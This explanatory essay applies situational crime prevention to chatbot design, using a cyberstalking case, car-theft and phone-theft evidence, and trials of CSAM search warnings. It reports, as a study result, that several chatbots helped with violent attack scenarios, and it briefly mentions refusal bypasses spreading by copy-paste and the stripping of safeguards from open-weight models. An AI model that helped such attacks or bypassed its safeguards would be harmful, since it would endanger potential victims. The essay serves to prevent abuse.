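# Designing conversational AI products so that foreseeable abuse is harder to carry out

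## What is situational crime prevention, and how could it apply to a chatbot?

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the immediate circumstances of an offence, rather than the offender's character or the later punishment. Most examples are physical, such as steering locks and brighter streets. A chatbot is also a setting in which people can prepare or commit offences, and the company that runs it controls nearly all of its features.

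Between about September 2023 and July 2024, James Florence Jr., an IT professional, made at least three chatbots that posed as a woman he had been stalking for years. He gave them her personal and professional details. According to the *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) in the U.S. District Court, District of Massachusetts, if a user asked a chatbot where she lived, it could reply with her real home address, followed by "Why don't you come over?" He used sites such as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which let users design their own characters and direct how those characters answer other people, according to the Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025).

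One response is to punish him. Federal agents searched his home in September 2024, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for cyberstalking and possession of child sexual abuse material. Many of his victims were still receiving threats from strangers who had seen his posts, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

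The other response is to change the product. A platform could reject any character whose description contains a street address, or stop every character from giving one out. It could do either without knowing about Florence. These measures would have taken away the one tool that talked to strangers on his behalf, but they would not have ended his campaign, because he also used fake profiles, doctored photographs and classified advertisements.

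### Why the setting matters

The approach began in the British Home Office, where researchers studied the treatment of offenders in the 1960s and 1970s, with discouraging results. But they found that whether a youth ran away or reoffended while living in a training school or probation hostel seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. They reasoned that if managers could prevent misconduct by changing how an institution was run, others might prevent everyday crime in a similar way.

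*Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines the method as a set of measures that reduce opportunity, meaning the features of a setting that make an offence possible, easy, safe or rewarding at a given moment. The measures target a highly specific form of crime and change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, so that a wide range of offenders see the crime as harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable.

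Situational crime prevention calls for measures designed for specific kinds of crime. Clarke illustrates this with a study of burglary in a British city. Thieves after cash and jewellery worked on foot in older houses near the centre, while thieves after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere to park. Better locks suited the first problem, and a clear view of parking places suited the second. "Harassment by chatbot" is likewise too broad a category to design against. A character that impersonates a private person and gives out her address calls for different measures from a chatbot that helps someone word a threat.

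Rational choice theory is one of three bodies of theory that support the method. The version that Clarke developed with Derek Cornish treats an offence as a decision. A person wants something commonplace, such as money, status, sex or excitement, and weighs the effort, risk and reward of getting it through crime. The person may decide hastily and with poor information, and Clarke rejects the economist's picture of a careful calculator. The reward need not be material. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *Step 40*, lists revenge and the respect of peers among the benefits that offenders seek, and these fit a harassment campaign better than money does. Clarke and Cornish also distinguish the slow decision to become involved in a kind of crime from the quick decisions people make while committing one, which are the decisions that situational measures target.

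Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979, holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender to meet a suitable target when no capable guardian is present. A guardian is a person or device whose presence discourages the offence. It can be a neighbour or, according to the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022), a lock, and is seldom a police officer. Crime can therefore rise even when the number of offenders does not. Felson and Clarke's *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (1998) attributes the burglary wave of the 1960s and 1970s to lighter goods and to more homes standing empty during the day. It reports that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

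In the Massachusetts case the guardian was missing because no person or automatic check read the character's description before strangers encountered it. Clarke added another category to the theory, the "crime facilitator", which is a tool such as a car or a gun that a particular offence depends on. The chatbot belongs in this category. New facilitators make new offences possible, and Graphika concluded in *Character Flaws* that character-making sites had done so, including the two that the Guardian named.

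Felson and Clarke go further and call opportunity a "root cause" of crime. They argue that nobody can commit a crime without the physical means, whereas many people from broken homes never offend and many from comfortable ones do. This argument is weak because a necessary condition is not always a root cause. Every house fire needs oxygen, but fire investigators do not usually name oxygen as the cause. Their experimental evidence is stronger. In the 1920s American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about the cheating and steal coins, and only a few children resisted every temptation. These are minor misdeeds, though, and the finding may not extend to crimes such as stalking. Clarke is nevertheless confident that the approach applies to every kind of crime, whether planned or committed in rage, and Wortley and Smallbone later edited a volume that extended it to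 sexual offences against children. How far Clarke's confidence is justified depends on the evaluations.

### The techniques

Clarke listed twelve techniques in 1992 and sixteen in 1997. The current list of 25, divided into five groups, comes from Cornish and Clarke's *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (2003). The everyday examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The right-hand column gives possible ways to apply each group to a site that hosts user-made characters.

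| Group | Everyday example | Possible counterpart on a character site |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | Reject descriptions that contain a street address |
| Increase the risks | Red light cameras | Link every published character to a traceable account |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on merchandise | Delete addresses and phone numbers from replies |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Remove impersonations fast, so that other users do not copy them |
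| Remove excuses | Signs reading "Shoplifting is stealing" | State, as the user creates a character, that real people must consent |

The groups overlap. For example, deleting an address from a reply lowers the reward of making the character and increases the effort of luring a stranger to the house. The order is deliberate because Cornish and Clarke regard effort, risk and reward as the core of the method and the last two groups as additions for particular offenders and places.

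Two side effects matter when judging a measure. Displacement occurs when blocked offenders switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime, as when a user turned away from one character site opens an account on another. Diffusion of benefits occurs when crime also falls beyond the places or targets the measure covered, which Felson and Clarke attribute to offenders overestimating its reach.

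### How it differs from deterrence by punishment

Punishment deters only people who believe they could be arrested, tried and sentenced, and who care about that when deciding what to do. Most situational measures do not depend on either. A steering lock stops a thief who has no fear of prison, and a platform that will not publish an address stops a user who has never heard of the cyberstalking statute.

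The two approaches overlap in the second group of techniques. An earlier definition by Clarke, from 1983, which Evidence-Based Policing reprints in its *Refresher*, includes increasing the risks of crime "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". That is deterrence, since it works through the fear of being caught. But while a longer sentence makes a later punishment more severe, a camera at a junction changes what a driver expects in the next few seconds. Clarke's most useful example for a communications product is Caller ID. Obscene calls were already illegal when telephone companies in New Jersey introduced it, but callers could then no longer count on staying anonymous, and such calls seem to have fallen substantially.

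Measures that raise the risk of detection depend partly on detection having consequences, such as a police report, a closed account or embarrassment. Penalties also depend on detection. Florence hid behind virtual private networks, which conceal a user's location, and foreign email services that kept no useful records. A nine-year sentence does little to deter a man who expects nobody to find him, so anything in the product that weakens that expectation also helps the criminal law.

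### Committed, opportunistic and provoked offenders

Cornish and Clarke describe three ideal types of offender, and the types respond to different measures.

The committed offender, or "anti-social predator", has decided to offend before reaching the scene and has few scruples or has already overcome them. This person assesses a setting for effort, risk and reward, so only measures that change those factors are likely to work. Florence, with sixteen years of harassment and more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, comes close to this type. A notice about consent would probably not deter him.

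The opportunistic offender is someone with a conscience and a stake in society who cheats on expenses or drives home drunk. Cornish and Clarke prefer the word "mundane", because in their view every offender takes opportunities. This type is distinguished by the need for an excuse. Their readiness to offend is provisional, so a well-timed reminder of the rule may stop them. A student who builds a chatbot of a classmate as a joke probably fits this type. So might some of the strangers who come across such a character and have not asked themselves whether it is based on a real woman.

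The provoked offender reacts to pressure, insult or frustration in the setting. The idea comes from the psychologist Richard Wortley, who noticed in studies of prisons and pubs that crowding and rude treatment led to violence. Wortley held that a situation can create the motive for an offence as well as provide the means. Cornish and Clarke accept the observation but apply it more narrowly. They argue that, except when life or physical safety is threatened, provocations trigger offences only in people who are already ready to offend. They also argue that provocations matter most where people face them repeatedly and cannot easily leave, as in a prison.

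That dispute matters for chatbots because a chatbot is a setting that responds to the user. In *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots and violence against women and girls. According to Swansea University's *Researchers at Law School involved in a new report on AI chatbots*, they concluded that platforms' design choices both encourage and enable such violence, so the harm is not simply the result of user misuse. Cornish and Clarke's reasoning supports "enable" much more readily than "encourage". A user, unlike a prisoner, can leave at any time. But some people talk to the same chatbot every day, and repetition is one of the conditions under which even Cornish and Clarke expect a weak provocation to have an effect. A designer who takes this possibility seriously would look at whether the chatbot agrees with a user's grievance and reinforces it over many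 conversations, as well as at what information it provides.

A developer seldom knows which type of offender is using a chatbot. Cornish and Clarke advise assuming the committed offender by default, since measures that stop a determined person will usually stop a hesitant one, but the reverse does not hold. They also caution that petty or plainly unenforceable rules may provoke defiance even in law-abiding people, and that a sign about shoplifting may give someone the idea of shoplifting. For a chatbot, this favours a short notice at the point where the prohibited act begins, backed by a block that works even if the user ignores the notice.

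### What a designer can change

The trained model, the system that produces the replies, is the most obvious place to intervene. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers can either train the model further to refuse harmful requests or suppress the capability itself so that the model cannot answer them. Products differ widely in how often they refuse, so an attacker's opportunity depends partly on which one they use. ASIS International reported in 2026 that when ten leading chatbots were tested with scenarios of violent attack, eight helped in more than half of their responses, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped.

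Classifiers are programs separate from the model that label inputs or outputs as allowed or prohibited. On a character site, a classifier could inspect the description a user writes, the messages strangers send and the replies they get. It can catch an address even if the model repeats it.

The interface, meaning the forms, buttons and notices through which people use the product, is the natural place for measures that remove excuses, but designers have neglected this use of it. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024) found that the systems it covered gave little or no warning that a particular query could amount to misuse.

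Connected tools, such as web search, email and image generation, change which offences a chatbot could be used to commit. Florence had to type in his victim's address, but a chatbot with a search tool might find the address for a stalker who did not have it. A designer can withhold a tool, restrict what it returns or require a person's approval before it acts.

Accounts determine who can use the product, how many identities one person can hold and what record remains afterwards. Defaults are the settings that apply until someone changes them, such as whether a new character is public or private. A private default adds only one click for a committed offender, but it makes publication a separate decision, at which point an opportunistic user often reconsiders.

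All these measures depend on the company keeping the model on its own servers. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) notes that content filters and access limits may depend on users reaching the model through a controlled connection, without obtaining its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the company's classifiers, interface, accounts and defaults. Only the safeguards built into the model itself remain, and a skilled user may be able to alter those too.

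### When an abuse is foreseeable

*Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023) points out that people may misuse generative AI applications in ways their creators did not anticipate. For design purposes, an abuse is foreseeable if a competent team could have described, before release, what kind of person would commit it, which feature they would use, and whom they would target. The team does not need to predict the specific person or date. Courts apply their own tests, and a company is not automatically liable for an abuse that its designers should have expected.

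Three kinds of evidence can suggest that an abuse is foreseeable. People may have committed it with older tools, the new feature may supply something the offence requires, or users, journalists and researchers may already have reported it in this product or a competitor's.

The Massachusetts case was foreseeable on the first two counts before anyone built a character site. By 2012 Florence had created a Facebook account in another victim's name with her address and phone number, and in 2017 he posted a Craigslist advertisement that appeared to come from the woman he later turned into a chatbot. Impersonating a woman to send strangers after her was an old offence. A site that lets any user write a persona, attach a photograph and publish the result gives an offender most of what he needs and automates the conversation.

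Designers can best act on such knowledge before release. Ekblom, in *Gearing Up Against Crime*, argues that when designers fail to anticipate the criminal use of a product, they leave victims and society a "legacy" of crime, and that later repairs are never as efficient as protection designed in from the start. He had buildings and cars in mind, which owners are slow to replace, so the legacy can last for years. A company can change a hosted chatbot overnight, so delaying a repair does less harm. That speed does not help when thousands of people have already downloaded the model, or when a woman's address is already in circulation.

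## How good is the evidence that removing opportunities reduces crime?

Ekblom's case for designing protection in from the start depends on such protection working. The longest record of whether it does comes from cars. Manufacturers have fitted them with anti-theft devices since the early 1960s, starting at different times in different countries. Police figures for car theft are also better than for most crimes, because most victims report it.

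### Steering locks

A steering column lock stops the wheel from turning once the key is out, so a thief who gets the engine running still cannot steer. From July 1961, West Germany required an anti-theft device, in practice this lock, on new cars and on all but the slowest new motorcycles. Owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. Britain relied instead on a voluntary agreement between manufacturers and the Home Office, which covered only new cars. Manufacturers fitted the locks to new models from January 1970 and to all new cars from January 1971.

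*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that West German thefts of all motor vehicles were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960, while British thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. The British locks did protect the cars that had them. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, sampled up to 460 London thefts each from 1969 and 1973 and found that the share involving new cars fell from 20.9% to 5.1%. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled over the same period. Only 37% of London's cars had a lock by 1973, so thieves still had plenty of cars without one to steal. Mayhew and her co-authors concluded that owners would benefit properly only if a whole class of cars became secure at the same time.

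The German half of this comparison once looked much stronger. In 1976 Home Office researchers reported that car thefts there had fallen by 63% between 1960 and 1963. Webb explains that the federal police included stolen motorcycles in the car figures before 1963 and excluded them from that year on, so most of the fall may have come from the change in counting. Separate figures for cars begin only in 1963, so nobody can now tell how far car theft fell when the locks arrived. Clarke reprints Webb's correction in his 1997 collection, but his introduction still says German car theft was greatly reduced "almost overnight" and dates the locks to 1963, one or two years late.

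The long-run German evidence is better. The number of vehicle thefts returned to its old level by 1970 and had doubled by 1980, but there were far more vehicles to steal, and by 1980 mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of thefts. Thefts of cars and other four-wheeled vehicles kept falling through the 1970s relative to the number on the road. Thefts of property from inside cars rose sharply over the same decades, so a general improvement in honesty or policing probably doesn't explain the fall.

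In Britain the rate of vehicle theft never fell. It rose from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles between 1980 and 1990, while thefts from vehicles doubled. Webb takes the slower growth in vehicle theft as a sign that the locks were holding it down. That may be right, but car stereos had also given thieves a new reason to break into cars, and victims had become more willing to report break-ins. The share of stolen cars that were never recovered also grew, which suggests the locks were better at stopping people who wanted a ride home than people who wanted to sell the car.

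Some of Germany's advantage over Britain may come from better locks rather than coverage. Germany tested its locks centrally, whereas London traffic police found in 1971 that they could force many of the British ones when moving badly parked cars. In the United States, car theft dropped as soon as the locks became compulsory on new cars in 1970, but theft from cars, which a steering lock does nothing to prevent, dropped too, so the locks may not explain the whole fall in car theft.

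### Immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting without a code from a chip in the key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and manufacturers introduced them model by model over the preceding three years. Whether a car had the device therefore depended on when it was made, not on the owner's caution or the risk of theft, which gave van Ours and Vollaard (2013) something close to an experiment in *The Engine Immobilizer*. They followed 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, allowing for each car's model, age and year of manufacture and for the general trend in theft.

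Cars with the immobiliser were 72% less likely to be stolen, while the risk to older cars without one rose by about 26%, an imprecise estimate. Subtracting the second figure from the first gave a net fall of 46%, but this is rough because the percentages apply to groups of cars whose sizes changed every year. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), put the net fall at 40%, which is the better figure to use. Averting one theft took 34 devices at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros.

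American data also suggest that immobilisers reduce car theft. General Motors began fitting them in 1986, starting with models that had high theft rates. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, compared these with similar models without immobilisers. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts of the protected models while new fell from 9.5 to 2.1 per 1,000 cars produced, while the comparison group's rate fell only from 4.5 to 4.3. A return to the average, which is likely in a group chosen for its unusually high theft rate, would not explain the whole fall, because the protected models ended up at half the comparison group's rate.

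Immobilisers work, and Farrell cites a review in which 15 of 16 studies found that they do. Researchers disagree about how much of the worldwide fall in car theft immobilisers explain. Farrell attributes all of it to them, including an 80% drop in the United States. Other researchers attribute about half of the fall to them in England and Wales and in Australia. In Australia, thefts of older cars fell at the same time as thefts of new ones, and immobilisers fitted only to new cars could not have reduced thefts of older ones. Farrell replies that a national programme fitted immobilisers to older Australian cars too. Farrell and Brown (2015) add that within Australia and Canada, theft fell first in the regions that adopted immobilisers first.

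The American claim is harder to accept in full. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that only about a third of cars on American roads had an immobiliser twenty years after immobilisers came on the market. Farrell argues that this third included the cars thieves most wanted. He may be right, but his controlled comparison covers one manufacturer and stops in 1995, and the rest of his argument depends on trends that moved together.

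### A car safeguard delivered as software

The closest parallel in this literature to patching a chatbot is a software update for Hyundai and Kia cars. Many of the companies' cars sold in the United States before November 2021 had no immobiliser, and social media videos showed how to steal them. Theft claims in the second half of 2023 were 11 times as high as in the first half of 2020, according to Automotive Dive. The companies began offering the update for free in February 2023. According to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*, an updated car starts only with the owner's key or an identical duplicate in the ignition, and has a window sticker to deter thieves.

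The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses American insurance claims, found 53% fewer theft claims on Hyundai and Kia cars that had received an anti-theft software update than on those still waiting for it. A follow-up by HLDI (2025) put the difference at 46%. Owners chose whether to get the update, so the updated cars may have belonged to more careful people who parked in safer places. But those cars should then have suffered less vandalism too, and IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports that their vandalism claims were 61% higher. The extra claims more likely came from thieves who broke in but failed to start the engine.

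The update did much less to reduce theft overall. By December 2023 fewer than a third of eligible cars had it, and total theft claims were still rising slowly. It also worked only if the driver locked the car with the key fob rather than by turning the key in the door, as Carscoops' *Hyundai And Kia Anti-Theft Software Upgrade Seems To Be Working* points out.

### Locks on stolen phones

In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which lets an owner make a stolen iPhone useless to whoever has it. This reduces the reward for theft, because the thief has much less to sell, but it doesn't make the phone harder to take.

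Phone theft reportedly fell sharply as kill switches spread. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) cited figures from New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, showing that robberies of Apple products had dropped by 19% in New York City and 38% in San Francisco, while thefts of Samsung products had risen. Smartphone robberies in London were down 40% by February 2015, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Smartphone Kill Switches Hailed As Phone Thefts Plummet* (2015). Surveys reported in Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) suggested that 3.1 million Americans had a phone stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014.

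This is much weaker evidence than the Dutch car study. The city figures are before-and-after counts released by officials who had campaigned for the locks. The two national surveys used slightly different methods, as Fox News' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* notes, and this may account for part of the drop. Apple didn't turn the lock on by default until autumn 2014, so for most of the period owners had to switch it on themselves. The contrast between Apple and Samsung is the most persuasive detail, since better policing should have helped both, but thefts of Samsung phones could have risen because more people were carrying them.

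### Domestic gas and suicide

Removing an opportunity can also prevent acts that are less casual than stealing a car or a phone. The standard example is suicide by gas in Britain. The gas piped into British homes was once poisonous, and many people used it to take their own lives. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers replaced it with non-toxic natural gas. Gas suicides disappeared, and the national suicide rate fell by about 40%, according to Clarke, who studied the case with Pat Mayhew. Most of the people who would have used gas did not turn to another method.

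Clarke's explanation is that gas had been in every home and no alternative was as easy to use. He adds that the urge to die is often a response to a crisis such as a bereavement, and may pass. The fall he describes came from gas, whereas a general improvement should have reduced suicide by every method. This is evidence against the rival explanation that people were becoming less suicidal for other reasons, but Clarke's account has no comparison country that would settle the matter. The rate among men later rose again as they used other methods more. Clarke attributes this to a separate increase in the number of men who wanted to die, but it could also be delayed displacement, and the two are hard to distinguish using national totals.

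The case shows that even a desperately motivated act can depend on the means available, but not that every such act does. A suicidal crisis often passes, whereas Florence kept up his harassment for sixteen years, and someone who persists that long has time to look for another tool.

### Weaknesses of the studies

Randomised trials are rare. Clarke describes one on shoplifting, in which researchers tried electronic tags, a new store layout and security guards in two shops each and left three shops unchanged. Tags and layout reduced theft, and guards did not. But the follow-up lasted only three to six weeks, sales staff undid some of the new layout, and the guards were elderly and untrained. Clarke concludes that such trials are seldom worth the trouble, and that many quick, rough evaluations will teach practitioners more. He is probably right for a shop manager deciding what to try next, but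 estimating how large the effects usually are requires better evidence than rough evaluations provide.

Selective publication makes the problem worse. Clarke says his collection focuses on successes, and its 23 case studies came from a pool three or four times that size. His introduction also lists some failures. Manufacturers made car radios that would not work without a code, but thieves kept stealing them until a blinking light showed which radios were protected. On the London Underground, pickpockets stood near signs warning of theft and watched which pockets passengers checked. These cases show how measures can fail, but nobody can say how often they do without a count of all the attempts.

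Many evaluations also follow events for less than a year, which is too short to see offenders adapt. Dutch car thieves needed about ten years to find a practical way round the immobiliser, and a one-year study would have missed this. Other projects changed so much at once that no one can tell which changes worked. For example, managers at New York's Port Authority Bus Terminal introduced eleven measures against misuse of the restrooms.

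Much of the research also comes from people who helped to develop the approach, a problem Clarke does not dwell on. The mistaken 63% came from one of the approach's founding studies and went uncorrected for years. That makes the Dutch result especially valuable, because Van Ours and Vollaard are economists and had a better design than most. They found a smaller effect than Farrell claims, but still a large one.

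### Objections to the theory

One objection to rational choice theory is that many offenders don't weigh risks and benefits. They hit people, smash things or harass others in anger, or because they find the act itself satisfying. Clarke answers that even an enraged person takes some account of risk and difficulty, and that the availability of handguns affects how many homicides occur. He also cites a fall of about 25% in obscene and annoying calls after Caller ID was introduced.

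These are reasonable examples, but the theory already allows for hasty and ill-informed decisions, so it is hard to think of any behaviour that would contradict it. Not all the measures depend on the theory, though. A steering lock stops an impulsive thief whether or not he has calculated anything, and he is less likely than a professional to come back with tools. In the car studies, the thieves who still succeeded were the ones who planned. Impulsiveness is a bigger problem for measures that rely on fear of detection or on conscience, because a person in a rage may not notice a camera or read a sign.

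The other long-standing objection is that situational measures treat symptoms and leave unemployment, discrimination and bad housing unchanged. Clarke replies that governments do not know how to make some of the changes that would matter, such as getting parents to love their children more. He also observes that crime rose in Sweden and some other European countries after they expanded welfare and reduced income inequality. That second point is poor evidence because much else changed in those years.

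Farrell replies that stealing a car is often an early offence for teenagers who go on to commit others, so preventing it might keep some of them out of crime altogether. If so, removing opportunities would eventually change the offenders as well. Farrell and Brown report that adolescent crime fell most, which is consistent with this idea, but it remains largely a conjecture. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) recommends both making crime harder to commit and longer-term work on trauma, stress and missing skills. Chatbot designers have a great deal of influence over how the chatbot works, but none over housing or schools.

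### What must hold for software

These results will carry over to chatbots only if a safeguard covers most of what an offender could use instead. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has an advantage over car makers, because it can fix a fault overnight for every user without users having to do anything. But offenders can still turn to rival chatbots and open-weight models, much as car thieves in Britain could turn to older cars. These alternatives may remain available for longer than the older cars did, because a downloaded model doesn't wear out. Old cars are eventually scrapped, and after twenty years almost 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser.

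Getting round the safeguard also has to involve effort or risk for the offender every time. Thieves who learned to force steering locks still had to stand in the street and force each one. The Hyundai and Kia thefts show how fast a method can spread on social media, but even those thieves had to find a car and break into it. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's refusal can spread just as fast, and the next person only has to paste it in.

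Unless the company finds and closes gaps quickly, a software safeguard may last only days or weeks, compared with ten years for the car immobiliser. Car makers had to close gaps too, and Farrell counts six generations of British immobiliser standards between 1993 and 2014. Software changes so quickly that an evaluation of one version may be out of date before anyone publishes it. It makes more sense to measure how long bypasses keep working across successive releases.

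It also matters how much the offence depends on the product. Gas was unusual because nothing else was as readily available. A chatbot that produces a realistic fake photograph for someone with no editing skill may be similar, at least until another tool offers the same. A chatbot that helps to word a threat is different, because the user could write the threat without it.

Finally, somebody has to count the harm itself. Police and insurers counted stolen cars independently of the manufacturers, and the insurers' records also revealed the extra vandalism. A chatbot company can easily count the requests it refuses, but that figure measures attempts, and a refused user may have succeeded elsewhere. Unlike car makers, the company can test a safeguard it is unsure about by switching it on for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. That would show what people do inside the product,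 but evidence on whether fewer women receive threats or find strangers at their door would still have to come from victims, the police or outside researchers.

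## Do blocked searches and warning messages stop people seeking child abuse material?

Looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a serious offence that search engines and pornography sites have already tried to prevent with software, and researchers have published some of the findings. CSAM means images, video or other material that depicts the sexual abuse of children. When an automatic check recognises a search for it, the company withholds the search results. A chatbot that refuses a request does much the same thing, so these safeguards offer the nearest field evidence for the design of conversational AI.

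Companies usually combine blocked searches with warning messages. Blocking removes the illegal results, so the search takes effort and brings no reward. A warning message appears when someone attempts a prohibited act and states the law, the harm or where to get help. It is meant to make the act seem riskier and harder to excuse. Unlike a block, it works only if people read it and change their minds. Companies tend to introduce both measures at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

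### Fake websites and random warnings

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, designed an experiment to test warnings on their own. He worked with a team that included Richard Wortley, the psychologist whose work on provocation Cornish and Clarke drew on. They built a honeypot, a website that looks genuine but exists to observe what visitors do. It was a working bodybuilding site called GetFit, with articles on muscle, sport and diet. The researchers used social media advertising to attract young Australian men to the site, where they had placed a fake advertisement for a pornography site called Just Barely Legal among the real ones.

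Software randomly sent each visitor who clicked the advertisement either straight to the site's landing page or to a full-screen warning that he had to dismiss first. The landing page had "enter" and "exit" buttons. Anyone who pressed "enter" saw a message apologizing for routine maintenance, because the site had nothing beyond the landing page.

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, reported on 419 people who clicked. Of the 100 who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 48% of the 99 who were warned that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. A warning that police can trace users through their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, worked almost as well. Two warnings about harm, one to the viewer and one to the women in the pictures, had less effect, but even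 the least effective of the four warnings cut the share who tried to enter to 62%.

The pornography on offer was lawful "barely legal" material, which shows women who are just over the legal age but may look younger. The researchers used it as a stand-in for CSAM for legal and ethical reasons. Advertising real abuse material, even if the advertisement led to none, would have invited strangers to attempt a serious crime. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, the researchers chose this substitute because earlier research suggested that such pornography can lead people to CSAM.

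The substitution could bias the results in either direction. Men with a passing interest in one kind of legal pornography lose very little by turning back, so they may be easier to deter than people with a settled sexual interest in children. But a threat of arrest should deter people more when they know they are committing a crime.

The next trial tested behaviour closer to an actual offence. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a fake site called Swap My Babe, which offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded their own sexual picture of a woman. The warning carried an endorsement from Australia's eSafety Commissioner and stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested. Without a warning, 60%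 of visitors tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those shown only the text and 38% of those also shown the animation. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

This trial also shows why a warning's effect should be measured against a group that saw no warning. Of the 177 people who saw the text version, 45% left at the warning screen and others left at the landing page, for a total of 57%. Among people who saw no warning, 40% also did not enter, so the warning's effect was 17 percentage points. People who clicked past the warning were more likely to press "enter" on the next page than people who had never seen one (78% against 64%), presumably because less determined people had already left.

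The comparison group had no extra screen to dismiss, so the interruption, rather than the wording, may explain part of the 17 points. But in the 2021 trial every warned group faced an interruption, and results still differed between wordings, which suggests that the wording matters too.

The other problem is that the groups were uneven, with 102, 177 and 249 people. Prichard and colleagues attribute the imbalance to their randomisation algorithm, but random assignment with equal odds would almost never split 528 people so unevenly. The algorithm may have used unequal odds, which would be harmless. But if people dropped out of the records at different rates before the researchers counted them, the groups may not have been alike.

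In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) used the barely legal site again to compare deterrent messages with messages that pointed towards therapy. About three quarters of the unwarned group tried to enter, against 35% to 47% of the groups that saw a warning. A deterrent message had the largest effect, but therapeutic messages also reduced attempts, and adding a picture to the therapeutic message didn't improve it. The published odds ratios imply that 73% of the 100 unwarned people tried to enter, the same percentage as in the 2021 paper, so the two papers may share a comparison group. If so, together they are weaker evidence than two separate trials would be.

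CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective" based on the 2021 and 2022 trials, meaning that anyone who deploys them is likely to get the intended result, which is that fewer people obtain CSAM. The trials are far from showing this, because they measured only whether visitors pressed one button, on one occasion, to enter a site that did not offer CSAM.

### Google and Microsoft after 2013

Evidence about real searches for child abuse material begins with events in 2013. In July the British prime minister publicly called on Google and Microsoft to act against the material. In November both companies announced that they were removing it from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings.

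*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) used Google's public statistics from January 2011 to August 2014 to track 72 English search terms closely tied to CSAM. Searches for them fell by 67% in about a year. Searches for adult pornography held steady, so people had not lost interest in sexual material or in Google. On Yandex, a Russian search engine that took no comparable steps, searches for the CSAM terms neither fell nor rose. They would have risen if large numbers of people had moved there from Google.

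The effect is large, concerns the behaviour the measures were meant to reduce, and is supported by two sensible comparisons. Its cause is less clear, because the fall began in July 2013, four months before the companies announced their measures. Steel writes that the companies deployed controls in mid-2013, so some may have been running before the announcement. Headlines about a coming crackdown may also have frightened people off early, much as Felson and Clarke say offenders overestimate the reach of other measures.

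No one can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the blocking, because people stop searching for things that a search engine no longer finds, whether or not a warning influenced them. The statistics cover particular search terms, and the vocabulary changes quickly. Steel had to draw up a new list because the 2009 list was out of date. Steel also accepts that some searchers may have moved to the dark web or to file-sharing networks, which these figures don't cover.

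### The Pornhub chatbot

In February 2021 Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub, began showing a warning to British users whose searches contained terms it linked to CSAM. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, the warning also states that no results exist, so blocking and warning were again combined. In March 2022 Aylo added reThink, a chatbot developed by the foundation, which appeared with the warning and directed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by another charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. The chatbot gave scripted answers and did not use generative AI.

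*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed the project up to August 2023, by which time Pornhub had displayed about 4.4 million warnings. Its best-known finding is that 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot* page describes a single warning as "enough to deter users in 82% of sessions". WIRED made a stronger claim in its headline, *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*.

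The 82% may include people who would have stopped without a warning, so it does not measure deterrence. The evaluators could not separate them out because Aylo gave them no data from before the warning existed. In the Swap My Babe trial, 40% gave up with no warning. The Pornhub warning would account for 12 of the 82 percentage points if 70% of sessions would have contained only one such search without it, and for none if the figure would have been 82% anyway.

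Some people stop after one search without seeing a warning. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found what looked like a rush of sessions with only one relevant search in Google's records after the March 2025 arrest of a former Danish politician in a CSAM case. Google showed no warning in Denmark. These people were probably reading the news and stopped because they had found what they wanted.

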